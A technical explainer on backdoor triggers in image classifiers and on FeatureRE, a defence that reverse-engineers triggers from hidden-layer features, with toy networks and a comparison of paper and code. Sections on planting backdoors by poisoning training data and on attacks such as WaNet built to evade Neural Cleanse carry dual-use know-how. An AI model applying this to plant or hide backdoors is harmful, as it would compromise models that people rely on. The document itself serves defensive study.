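# Reverse-engineering backdoor triggers through subspaces of a network's hidden features

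## What is a backdoor trigger, and why search for it in a network's features?

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour that makes the classifier output a label an attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular change, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker, a colour filter or a warp too slight for a person to notice. The classifier works normally on all other pictures, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. Some papers call a backdoor a "Trojan".

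Trigger inversion, or trigger reverse engineering, is a family of defences that try to reconstruct the trigger from a trained network and a few clean pictures. The first methods searched for the trigger among pixels. Later ones, of which FeatureRE (2022) is the best known, also search among the numbers the network computes between picture and label.

### Classifiers, hidden layers and features

An image classifier is a function that takes an array of pixel values, x, and returns one score for each class it knows. The class with the highest score becomes the label. In a neural network this function is a chain of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoor attacks on such networks, write a layer as

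a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), with a_0 = x.

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a table of weights w_i, adds the constants b_i, and applies a simple non-linear function φ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the layer's output a_i is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The layers between the picture and the final scores are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the scores agree with the known labels of a large set of example pictures.

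A picture's features are its activations at one chosen hidden layer. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to more complex shapes. Choosing a layer splits the network into a feature extractor A, which turns the picture into features, and a head B, which turns features into a label. The whole classifier is then B(A(x)), where x is the picture. By default, FeatureRE splits the network at the last convolutional layer, the last one that slides small filters across the picture, so the head does little more than convert features into scores.

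### How a backdoor gets in

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures, changes their labels to the target label, and lets training run as usual. Since the trigger is the one thing these mislabelled pictures have in common, the network learns to associate it with the target label.

Gu and colleagues did this to a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector then classified about 90% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. An attacker doesn't need to control much of the training data.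 Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned pictures to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 and succeeded more than 90% of the time, without knowing the model or seeing the rest of the data.

Someone who supplies the finished model can do more than poison its training data. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also lists tampering with the training process and editing the weights directly. This affects the choice of defence, because a user who downloads a network without its training data cannot clean that data.

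Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean pictures that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define the second more carefully, as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ],

where f is the classifier, T adds the trigger and y is the true class. The condition leaves out pictures that already belong to the target class. Without it, an accurate ten-class network with no backdoor at all would score about 10%.

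An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged BA. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A clean network had a BA of 94.88%, while a backdoored one had a BA of 94.54% and an ASR of 99.91%. That attack was all-to-one, meaning that every triggered picture goes to a single target label. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, usually the next label in the list. The network must still recognise the true class to give the intended wrong answer, so ASR cannot rise far above BA. On a set of face photographs where BA was 78.84%, the all-to-all version of the same attack reached an ASR of 78.72%, compared with 99.99% for all-to-one.

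### What the defender has, and what the defender wants

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022), which presents FeatureRE, assumes that the defender has full access to the model and a small set of correctly labelled clean pictures. The experiments mostly use ten pictures per class. For CIFAR-10, that is 100 pictures, compared with the 50,000 used to train the network.

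Full access means the defender can read every weight and activation, and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift if any pixel or feature changed slightly. These gradients make a search feasible. The defender does not have the training data and does not know the trigger or how the attacker planted it. The target label is also unknown, so the defender has to try every label. Comparing a triggered picture with a clean one would make the search much easier, but the defender has no triggered pictures.

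*Neural Cleanse*, the 2019 paper by Wang, Yao and colleagues that started trigger inversion, distinguishes three tasks for someone in this position. Detection means deciding whether a model is backdoored and, if so, identifying the target label. Reconstruction means producing a trigger. Removal means repairing the model, and it succeeds if ASR falls while BA stays steady. Researchers score detection over a collection of backdoored and clean models, but they measure ASR and BA over pictures given to a single model, so a "93%" could refer to models or pictures within the same paper.

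Success at one task does not guarantee success at the others. In one backdoored face recogniser that Neural Cleanse examined, the attacker's trigger was a square in the bottom right corner, covering 7% of the picture. The method correctly flagged the model, but the trigger it found was less than a tenth of that size and in a different place. It still activated the backdoor. In this field, a "reconstructed" trigger usually means one that activates the backdoor, not necessarily the original.

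### Neural Cleanse: looking for a small patch

Neural Cleanse describes a triggered picture as

x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The pattern t is a picture of the trigger. The mask m holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel: at 0 the original pixel stays, at 1 the pattern replaces it completely. (This mask covers pixels. The feature masks of later methods cover hidden units.) For a candidate label y_t, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

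loss(f(x'), y_t) + λ|m|

over the clean pictures. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to y_t. The second is a penalty on the total of the mask's values, and it keeps the trigger small. The method adjusts the weight λ as it goes, so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the pictures to y_t.

The penalty on mask size is essential because every classifier, even a clean one, has some change that pushes all pictures into a given class. For example, pasting an aeroplane over every picture would get them all classified as "airplane". A backdoor requires a change no larger than the attacker's trigger, which is normally far smaller than a pasted aeroplane. So the defender runs the search once per label and compares the mask sizes. Neural Cleanse scores each label by taking the distance of its mask size from the median and dividing it by 1.4826 times the median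 of all such distances. The constant puts the score on the scale of a standard deviation. A label with an unusually small mask and a score above 2 counts as infected. In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2. The search can be slow, and took 5.2 hours for a face recogniser with 1,283 labels.

### The attacks that later tests use

Nine attacks recur in the literature on feature-based inversion.

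- BadNets overwrites a small area of the picture with a fixed pattern, such as a bright square in a corner.
- Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a faint copy of a fixed image into the whole picture.
- SIG, which Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, introduced, adds a faint ripple of brightness to training pictures of the target class and leaves their labels alone.
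- The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues slightly distorts pictures of the target class to make them hard to classify, then adds a trigger, so that the labels look right and the network leans on the trigger.
- The filter attack recolours the whole picture in the manner of an Instagram filter.
- WaNet, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the picture with a small, smooth warp that is the same every time.
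- The input-aware dynamic attack (IAD), which Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, published a year earlier, uses a second network to draw a different pattern for each picture, and a pattern made for one picture does not work on another.
- ISSBA, from Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, hides a short string of text in each picture as invisible noise, which also differs from picture to picture.
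- BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels in the picture, by default from 256 to 32 per channel if the original has 8 bits, and smooths over the result with dithering.

SIG and the clean-label attack differ from other attacks in how the attacker plants the backdoor. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) contrasts clean-label attacks like these, which leave poisoned pictures correctly labeled, with "dirty-label" ones, which give them a false label. The difference matters a good deal to someone inspecting training data but less to a defender who has only the finished model, since the clean-label attack's trigger may well be an ordinary corner patch.

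### Why a small fixed pattern is not enough

BadNets and Blend fit the Neural Cleanse formula exactly, but most of the other attacks do not. In the formula, each new pixel depends only on the old pixel at the same spot, and m and t are the same for all pictures. A warp takes each pixel from a neighbouring position, which the formula cannot express. A filter alters every pixel according to its own colour. Some filters come close to the formula, since fading a picture towards one tint is a kind of blend, but the mask then has to cover the whole frame, and a search for unusually small masks will miss it. Where the trigger differs for each picture, as in IAD and ISSBA, there is no single t to find. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) traces all these failures to one cause: the older methods search only among pixels, while the attackers build their triggers in other spaces, such as colour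 signals, warps or numerical precision.

Experiments support this. Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on WaNet models for four datasets, and all of them passed as clean. Their first attempts had failed because networks trained in the ordinary way learned the pixel-level traces that warping leaves behind, and Neural Cleanse detected them by finding a small scatter of dots. The attack evaded detection only after they added a "noise mode", in which randomly warped pictures keep their true labels, so that only the exact warp activates the backdoor. What a defender can find therefore depends on what the network learned, which may be cruder than what the attacker designed. Nguyen and Tran report that IAD models pass the same test. They were testing their own attacks, so one would expect good results, but the mismatch with the formula gives an independent reason to believe them.

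### Different pixels, similar features

However a trigger alters the pixels, it must make the head choose the target label. In an all-to-one attack, the head must map the features of triggered pictures of frogs, trucks and ships to the same label. It would be natural for those features to have something in common, even if the pixels did not.

Early evidence of this came from patch triggers. In their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons. Neural Cleanse ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer of six models by how strongly they responded to the trigger. The top 1% were enough to make the backdoor work when all the others were set to zero. The attacker's trigger and the reconstructed one also activated the same neurons. In the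 face recogniser with the misplaced trigger, the two triggers looked nothing alike, but the reconstructed one still raised those neurons' average activation from 2.14 on clean pictures to 8.10, compared with 17.11 for the original.

The papers often call triggers such as filters and warps "feature-space triggers" because of how the attacker makes them. The name can mislead, because a BadNets patch must also change the hidden features to change the label. Wang and colleagues designed FeatureRE on the premise that both kinds of trigger push some group of hidden units to nearly the same values in every triggered picture. On this premise, a defender could look for those shared values even when the pixel changes have no common pattern.

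## What does it mean for a backdoor to occupy a subspace of features?

The features of any picture can be treated as a single point in a space with one axis for each unit in the chosen layer. If some of these hidden units take nearly the same values in every triggered picture, the points that share those values form a flat set in this space. FeatureRE looks for that set, which Wang and colleagues call the Trojan hyperplane.

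### The set H

They define it as

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t},

where a is a vector of features, m is a feature mask and t is a pattern of feature values. In FeatureRE's convention, a mask entry of 1 marks a backdoor unit and 0 marks a benign one. A point belongs to H if its masked units match the pattern, whatever the other units do.

If the layer has d units and the mask fully marks k of them, the definition fixes those k coordinates and leaves the other d − k free. H is therefore an affine subspace of dimension d − k, which is a flat set, like a line or a plane, that need not pass through the origin. A hyperplane has dimension d − 1, so the name is exact only when k = 1.

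For CIFAR-10 images, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, outputs 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, or 8,192 features. FeatureRE limits the mask to 5% of these by default, so a mask of zeros and ones can fix up to about 410 features. The method assumes the trigger acts along these axes, which span the small backdoor subspace. H, the set of points that agree on those axes, is much larger, with about 7,780 dimensions.

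FeatureRE doesn't check the equation for H directly. It takes the features a of a clean picture and builds the splice

a' = (1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t,

then checks whether the head B gives a' the target label. With a mask of zeros and ones, this overwrites the masked units and keeps the rest, and a' is the point of H closest to a. Masks with fractional entries are messier. An entry of 0.01 moves a unit only 1% of the way to the pattern, although the equation, read literally, would still require an exact match.

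Saying that a backdoor occupies a subspace of features makes two claims, and neither implies the other. The first is that triggered pictures land on or near H. The second is that the head gives the target label to any clean picture whose masked units take the pattern's values. A group of dead units that output zero for every picture satisfies the first claim but has no effect on any label. The head can also respond to H even though the attacker's pictures mostly miss it, as an example below shows.

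### From "works on any picture" to "independent of the picture"

Wang and colleagues describe the activations that represent the backdoor as "orthogonal" to the others, by which they mean that trigger features and content features can vary independently. They don't mean only that the dot product is zero, as in ordinary geometry. That would be trivially true here, since the masked and unmasked parts of a vector have no non-zero coordinate in common, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

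*Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses "orthogonal" in yet another sense, to compare directions in the space of the network's weights. A backdoor is orthogonal in this sense if learning the clean task changes the weights at right angles to the gradients for triggered pictures, so the network keeps the backdoor while it learns the clean task. This definition concerns training and does not imply that any unit takes a fixed value.

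The argument for independence, as FeatureRE defines it, starts from the fact that an all-to-one trigger works on any picture, so changing the content while keeping the trigger does not change the label. Wang and colleagues infer that once the network recognises the trigger's features, it outputs the target label regardless of the other features. They conclude that changing either group of features does not affect the other, and that the trigger's activations form a hyperplane. They support this intuition with plots of six backdoored networks but do not prove it.

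The premise is reasonable for an attack with an ASR near 100%, but sharing a label does not imply sharing features, because a head maps many feature vectors to the same label. *TrojanZoo* (2020), a study of backdoor attacks and defences, notes that the part of the model after the feature extractor is often a single fully connected layer and so close to linear. A linear head with ten classes predicts the target class when nine inequalities hold, one against each other class. H consists of equations, which are far stricter. A clean network also labels thousands of different frogs correctly without giving them all the same features.

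A fixed patch gives a better reason to expect constant values. A filter that covers only the patch receives the same pixels in every picture, so its output must be the same too. This reasoning applies better to early layers than to late ones, where each unit usually responds to most of the picture. It does not apply to a warp or a colour filter, so for those triggers the network would have to learn to produce constant values.

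### A network with three features

A toy network makes the gaps easier to see. Let c1 and c2 describe the picture's content, each between 0 and 4, with c1 counting as evidence for the true class and c2 for the target class. Let s be a trigger feature that equals 0 on clean pictures. The head compares the two classes using the score gap, target minus other:

g = c2 − c1 + 2s − 3.

The target wins when g is positive. On a clean picture, that requires c2 to exceed c1 by more than 3. If the trigger sets s = 4, g becomes c2 − c1 + 5, which is at least 1 even in the worst case of c1 = 4 and c2 = 0, so the target always wins. H is the plane s = 4, and the content can vary freely within it. FeatureRE assumes this situation.

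Now keep the same head and change the trigger, so that it produces

s = 2 + (c1 − c2)/2.

Substituting this into the formula gives g = 1 for every picture. The attack always succeeds and the score gap is constant, but s now ranges from 0 to 4 and depends entirely on the content. A constant label therefore does not imply that the features are constant, or even that they are independent of the content. An attack that tailors its trigger to each picture, as IAD does, could in principle behave like this.

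In this second version, splicing s = 4 into any clean picture still makes the head output the target label, although the attacker's own pictures reach the plane s = 4 only at c1 = 4 and c2 = 0. A search based only on the labels of spliced features would find the plane, but it could return a trigger feature value that the real trigger almost never produces.

The remaining gap is between constant features and constant units. Go back to the trigger that always sets s = 4, and rotate the axes of c2 and s by 45 degrees. In place of c2 and s, the layer now outputs

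u = (c2 + s)/√2 and v = (s − c2)/√2,

and the head changes to match:

g = (3u + v)/√2 − c1 − 3.

Every picture gets the same score gap as before, so BA and ASR are unchanged. The triggered pictures still lie in a plane, u + v = 4√2, but neither unit is constant on it. As c2 increases from 0 to 4, u rises from 2.83 to 5.66 and v falls from 2.83 to 0.

A mask that selects whole units cannot describe this plane. If it marks both u and v, and overwrites them with their values at the midpoint c2 = 2, which are 4.24 and 1.41, the gap becomes 7 − c1. The network then always predicts the target, but the splice has also replaced every picture's c2 with 2. Marking u alone works nearly as well. The gap is then 6 − c1 − c2/2, which is positive everywhere except for a tie at c1 = c2 = 4, but a larger c2 now lowers the gap instead of raising it. In both cases the mask has overwritten content along with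 the trigger, which cannot be detected from the labels alone.

Checking how much the masked units vary across triggered pictures would help. If c2 varies evenly over its range, u has a standard deviation of 0.82, well above FeatureRE's default limit of 0.25. But this comparison depends on the scale of the layer's outputs, which is arbitrary. Dividing the outputs by ten and multiplying the head's weights by ten leaves the classifier unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.08. Wang and colleagues cite this freedom to rescale as a reason it is hard to constrain activation values. A unit can only be called "nearly constant" relative to how much it varies on clean pictures.

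### Why the last layer is not a guarantee

Wang and colleagues argue that in a successfully backdoored network, different units should respond to trigger and content by the last convolutional layer. If that layer mixed the two, they reason, benign accuracy or attack success rate would fall. They also cite earlier research that found deeper layers more "disentangled", meaning that different units respond to different concepts, and argue that once trigger and content are separate at one layer, they stay separate at all later ones.

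The rotated network is a counterexample to the step about BA and ASR, at least if separation means separate units. Two of its three units mix trigger and content, yet it loses no accuracy on either task. The step about later layers has a similar weakness, because a layer's table of weights can be a rotation.

This leaves a tendency that may not hold in a given network. I would not dismiss it, because individual units are special in one sense. The non-linear function φ acts on each unit separately, so a rotation in the middle of a real network usually changes what the network computes. But an attacker can work against the tendency. When Wang and colleagues trained networks specifically to break the separation, the attack still had an average ASR of 93.67%.

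If some units are nearly constant on triggered pictures, that may be because the network assigns all those pictures to the target class, rather than because the trigger acts on those units directly. Training tends to pull the last-layer features of each class towards that class's average, an effect called neural collapse. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 results that fit this explanation. The average features of triggered pictures from the nine other classes lay 1.1 to 1.8 units from the target class's clean average, compared with 5.1 to 6.2 for clean pictures from the same classes.

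If the target is "airplane", a mask fitted to such pictures might select units that respond to aeroplanes in general, and clean aeroplanes would then lie near H as well. The pull towards the class average does seem incomplete. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) found that every backdoored model it examined showed weaker collapse than clean models on at least one measure. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing how the masked units respond to triggered pictures and to clean pictures of the target class.

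### Units, directions, regions and leftovers

In the first version of the toy network, the backdoor is at once a single unit (s), a direction, a region where s is above 3.5, and whatever remains after removing the content features. In general, these are four different claims, but papers often conflate them.

FeatureRE makes the claim about units, which is that a small set of them takes a fixed pattern. This claim depends on the choice of axes, as the rotation showed.

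The claim about a direction allows the trigger to act through a weighted combination of many units. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, define the backdoor direction at layer l as the average change that the trigger makes to the features:

r = (1/n) Σ (A(x_t) − A(x)),

where A gives the features at that layer, x_t is the triggered version of picture x, and the sum runs over n pairs. In the toy network with s = 4, r is (0, 0, 4) before the rotation and (0, 2.83, 2.83) after it, the same arrow described in different coordinates. The authors studied vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and pass vectors for those patches through a series of layers. They consider a search for backdoor neurons "less principled" in such models because features there need not line up with individual units.

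Any trigger has an average direction, though, even if that direction doesn't explain the attack. For the content-dependent trigger, s = 2 + (c1 − c2)/2. If c1 and c2 vary evenly and independently, the average change is 2 along the s axis. Adding this change to clean pictures gives only about 72% of them the target label, while the actual trigger gives it to all of them. The direction's effect therefore needs a separate test. Computing the direction also requires triggered pictures, which a defender does not have.

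Fixing the value along one direction defines a hyperplane, but fixing a pattern over 410 units does not. UNICORN, the 2023 successor to FeatureRE, combines the two ideas. Wang and colleagues describe the trigger as producing a specific value along one "compromised direction", the direction in which triggered and clean features differ most. But their algorithm represents this direction by a mask over units, limited by default to 10% of the layer. In the ResNet-18 example, the mask can therefore fix up to about 819 separate values, rather than the single value in their definition.

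The claim about a region, which is looser still, is that triggered pictures cluster in one part of feature space, away from clean ones. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) calls this "latent separability" and notes that researchers have already built attacks as counterexamples. Separability is easy to confuse with H because both involve hyperplanes. In their paper on BAN, Xu and colleagues say FeatureRE observed that hyperplanes can separate backdoored features from benign ones. In the toy network, the plane s = 2 separates the two groups, while the plane s = 4 contains the triggered one. If s took values anywhere from 4 to 40 on triggered pictures, s = 2 would still separate them from clean ones, but no plane of the form s = constant would contain them all. Zhang and colleagues also use "trojan hyperplane" when discussing separation,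 and illustrate it with a flat boundary between triggered and clean samples.

The claim about leftovers is the basis of BTI-DBF, the method presented in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024). BTI-DBF looks for the features that the network needs to classify clean pictures and treats the rest as backdoor features. Its mask therefore uses 1 for benign features, the reverse of FeatureRE's convention. This approach needs only clean pictures, but a feature can be unnecessary for classifying them and still have nothing to do with a backdoor. If the toy network had a fourth feature that the head ignored, BTI-DBF would treat it as a backdoor feature along with s.

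### Five separate assumptions

FeatureRE's geometry combines five assumptions, and a network can violate any one of them while satisfying others.

- Few units: the trigger controls the label through a small share of the layer's units, no more than 5% under FeatureRE's default. A backdoor that spreads a weak signal over half the layer would break this, even if each unit's value were perfectly constant.
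- Near-constant values: those units take almost the same values in every triggered picture, relative to their normal variation. The trigger with s = 2 + (c1 − c2)/2 breaks this.
- Independence from content: the head outputs the target label for those values whatever the content features are, and the trigger can set them without depending on the content. The splice relies on this, since it combines trigger values with content features from an untouched picture. A real trigger may alter both, for instance when a patch covers part of the object, so the spliced vector may not match the features of any actual picture.
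- Alignment with units: the trigger's effect lies along the axes of individual units, so that a mask can isolate it. The rotated network breaks this and nothing else about the attack changes.
- One target: all triggered pictures go to the same label.

All-to-all attacks show why the last assumption matters. Suppose a trigger adds the same change to the features of every picture, and the head is linear. The trigger then adds a fixed amount to each class's score. With three classes, sending class 1 to class 2 requires adding more to class 2's score than to class 1's. Sending 2 to 3 requires adding more to 3 than to 2, and sending 3 to 1 requires adding more to 1 than to 3. No three numbers can meet all these requirements, so an all-to-all backdoor must change the features differently for different classes, or combine trigger and content in a non-linear head.

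Zhang and colleagues point out a related problem with attacks that apply only to pictures from one source class. Such attacks make benign features part of the trigger, because the network has to recognise the source class as well as the attacker's pattern. FeatureRE's algorithm allows for both cases by searching over pairs of source and target classes. Within one pair the target label is constant again, so each pair could have its own H, though the other four assumptions would still have to hold.

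## How does FeatureRE search for the subspace?

FeatureRE has to find the mask m and the pattern t without seeing a single triggered picture. The obvious start is to move the Neural Cleanse search from pixels to features. For a candidate target label y_t, this means looking for the m and t that minimise

loss(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y_t),

where a holds the features of clean pictures and B is the head. Wang and colleagues begin with this formula, but on its own it has far too many solutions.

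### Why the search needs constraints

If every mask entry is 1 and t holds the features of one clean aeroplane image, t replaces the features of every input, much like pasting the aeroplane over every picture. The loss for the target class "airplane" is then close to zero, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

Limiting the mask to a few units doesn't help much, because feature values have no upper limit. In the toy network of the previous section, overwriting c2 with 100 makes the network predict the target class for every picture, even though c2 describes ordinary content. Pixel values can't be pushed this far because they stay between 0 and 255. The feature search is therefore ill-posed, meaning that many answers fit equally well, and most of them have nothing to do with a backdoor.

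Wang and colleagues respond by accepting only patterns that a slightly altered picture can produce. They add a trigger generator F, a U-Net that takes in a picture and returns one of the same size, and they search for F and m together. The pattern t is no longer free. It is the average of the masked features of F's pictures. The full problem is to minimise, over F and m,

loss(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y_t), with t = mean(m ⊙ A(F(x))),

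subject to three limits:

- image change: the mean squared error between F(x) and x is at most 0.15;
- spread: the standard deviation of m ⊙ A(F(x)) across pictures is at most 0.25;
- mask size: m covers at most 5% of the features.

The limit on image change rules out pasting an aeroplane over the picture. It applies to normalised inputs, meaning pixel values after subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For CIFAR-10 that standard deviation is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an even change to the whole picture can shift each value by about 20 of the 256 brightness levels. A stronger change is also allowed if it covers few pixels. For example, Wang and colleagues' own BadNets trigger is a yellow square of 3 × 3 pixels. On a picture of average colour, a pure yellow square of that size would use about a third of the limit.

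The limit on spread enforces the assumption that the values are nearly constant. Without this limit, F could push frogs and trucks to the target label in unrelated ways, and the average of their features might not resemble the features of either.

The limit on the mask's size keeps the splice from replacing the picture's content. It does not strictly restrict the mask to a small group of units, because mask entries can be fractions. If "size" means the sum of the entries, as in Neural Cleanse, then a mask with 0.05 on all 8,192 units of the ResNet-18 layer is about the same size as one with 1 on 410 units and 0 on the rest.

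### One pair of labels, step by step

The algorithm takes one pair at a time, for instance source "frog" and target "airplane".

1. Split the trained network into the extractor A and the head B. Their weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Draw a batch of clean frogs, x, and compute their features a = A(x).
3. Pass the same frogs through F and compute the features of the results, A(F(x)).
4. Average the masked features to get t.
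5. Splice t into a, run the head on the result, and compute the loss towards "airplane".
6. Add a penalty if the image change or the spread exceeds its limit, and update F by gradient descent while holding m still.
7. Recompute the loss with the new F, add a penalty if the mask exceeds its limit, and update m while holding F still.
8. Repeat for up to 400 epochs, then flag the pair if more than 80% of the spliced feature vectors get the label "airplane".

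One flagged pair is enough to flag the model. The 80% applies to spliced features, which may not match those of any actual picture. The next section examines whether F's pictures themselves work as triggers.

When a quantity exceeds its limit, the penalty is a weight times the whole quantity, not just the excess. A picture change of 0.16 adds a penalty of w₁ × 0.16, while a change of 0.14 adds none. Wang and colleagues adjust the three weights during the search, as Neural Cleanse does, until the result is within the limits.

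FeatureRE trains F with a learning rate of 0.001 and the mask m with a rate of 0.1. Both use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The default batch size is 128 pictures, but a single source class usually has only ten clean pictures, so FeatureRE fits F and m to the same ten frog pictures again and again.

### One update with invented numbers

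The toy network from the previous section is small enough to trace by hand. Its features are c1, c2 and s, and the target wins when

g = c2 − c1 + 2s − 3

is positive. All the numbers below are invented. The mask limit plays no part, since 5% of three units is less than one unit.

Suppose two clean pictures have features (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). Their score gaps are −5 and −4, so the network assigns both to the other class. Suppose also that F leaves c1 and c2 unchanged but raises s to 0.6 in the first picture and 2.0 in the second, and that the mask is currently (0, 0, 0.5).

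The average value of s is 1.3. Half of it goes into the splice, so both clean pictures get s = 0.65, and the gaps rise to −3.7 and −2.7. The average cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is 3.25. (The published formula multiplies by m twice, once in t and once in the splice. That makes no difference for entries of 0 or 1 but would turn 0.5 into 0.25, so this example applies the mask once.)

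The masked values of s are 0.3 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.35. That exceeds the limit of 0.25, so with a weight of 1 the objective rises by 0.35, to 3.60. In the gradient, the loss pushes both values of s upwards and the spread penalty pushes them together. The combined push is 0.73 on the lower value and 0.23 on the higher one. Suppose F's new weights produce s = 1.3 and s = 2.2. The average is now 1.75, and the standard deviation of the masked values has fallen to 0.225, within the limit.

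The search then updates the mask. The mask's gradient is −3.27 for s, about −0.01 for c1 and 0 for c2, because F changes s in every picture and leaves the others unchanged. One plain gradient step at a rate of 0.1 raises the entry for s from 0.50 to 0.83 and barely moves the rest. The gaps are now about −2.1 and −1.1. The network still assigns both pictures to the other class, so the attack success rate is still zero, but further steps will raise the spliced value of s past 2.5 and make both gaps positive.

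The example also shows a weakness, since the arithmetic did not depend on s being a planted trigger. If F could raise c2 with a small change to the picture, the same steps would mark c2 instead.

### What the published code does

The paper's main text puts the default split of the network at the last convolutional layer, but its appendix puts it at the penultimate layer, which in a ResNet-18 could also mean the 512 averaged values that feed the final layer. For this network, the published code, RUSSS's *FeatureRE* (2022), uses the output of the last convolutional block, after negative numbers are replaced with zero and before the averaging. This gives the 8,192 features described earlier, all zero or above.

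The head then consists of an average over each channel's 4 × 4 grid and one fully connected layer, both of which are linear. Averaging discards each activation's grid position, so the labels alone cannot determine where within a channel the mask should lie.

Some of the code's default settings differ from the paper's.

| Setting | Paper | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on image change | 0.15 | 0.15 |
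| Limit on spread | 0.25 | 1 |
| Limit on mask size | 5% | 3% |
| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Warm-up before the main search | none | 100 epochs |
| Main search | 400 epochs | 400 epochs |

The spread limits are not directly comparable, because the code divides the total spread of the masked features by the sum of the mask's entries. A low mask entry alone therefore can't conceal a unit's variation, but the features can still meet the limit when a few units vary widely and many others vary little.

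The code also departs from the paper's method in two ways. During the warm-up, F learns to alter pictures so that the ordinary network gives them the target label, with no mask or splicing, so the main search starts from an F that already has some effect. The main search then splices each generated picture's own masked features into the features of a randomly chosen clean picture, instead of using the average pattern t. This is a stricter test than the paper's, because an average can work even if few of the individual values do. Here the values from one picture have to work with the content of another, which is close to requiring that they be independent of content.

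The code also adds a term to F's loss that is missing from the paper's objective. The term is five times the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between the average features of F's pictures and those of clean pictures from the target class. It pushes F away from solutions that merely give a frog picture the features of an aeroplane, which is relevant to the weakness in the toy example.

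After the warm-up, FeatureRE penalizes image change or spread that exceeds its limit. The penalty's weight is 10 × (1 + e), where e is the excess as a fraction of the limit. For example, an image change of 0.30 is twice the limit, so e = 1 and the weight is 20. The penalty disappears once the quantity is back within its limit. FeatureRE similarly penalizes an attack success rate below 90%, with a weight that grows as the rate falls.

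At the end of each epoch, the code computes a score called the mixed value, which is the similarity to the target class minus the attack success rate, plus any relative excess over the three limits. Lower is better, and the configuration sets a threshold of −0.75. If the detector flags models that score below this threshold, as the setting's name suggests, then a model with a 100% success rate is flagged only if the similarity is also under 0.25. At 80%, the paper's cut-off, the similarity would have to be under 0.05. Running the code with its defaults may therefore test a noticeably different detector from the one in the paper.

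### Choosing which labels to search

A network with N classes has N possible all-to-one attacks and N(N − 1) possible pairs, so checking them all takes N² searches. That is 100 searches for CIFAR-10, but 40,000 for the 200-class subset of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) that Wang and colleagues use. At 400 epochs per search, running all 40,000 is impractical.

FeatureRE borrows a scheduler from *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The scheduler treats choosing which label or pair to continue with as a multi-armed bandit problem, like a gambler deciding which of several slot machines to keep playing. It gives each label or pair, called an arm, a short trial of two rounds, then repeatedly picks one to continue. With probability 0.7 it picks the arm with the best record, and with probability 0.3 it picks one at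 random, so that a bad start doesn't eliminate the true target.

The record combines how fast an arm's trigger has been shrinking with how small it is now:

A = (first size − current size) / time spent + 100,000 / current size.

The printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would reward triggers that fail to shrink, but the accompanying text makes the intended order clear. The rate of shrinking matters more at first, but the second term dominates as triggers become small.

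The random picks matter because early results are unreliable. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 backdoored models from each round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. After the trial rounds, the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60–70% of the models. Continued scheduling raised this to around 90%, but in the rest the true target never had the smallest trigger.

Shen and colleagues can also discard unlikely arms before the search begins. For all-to-one attacks, they keep a label only if its score ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean pictures. They reason that a network trained on many poisoned pictures, such as frogs and trucks labelled "airplane", learns to give "airplane" a slightly higher score even when there is no trigger. On ImageNet models, this filter cut 1,000 labels to 20. The reasoning does not apply to clean-label attacks, because they don't mislabel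 training pictures.

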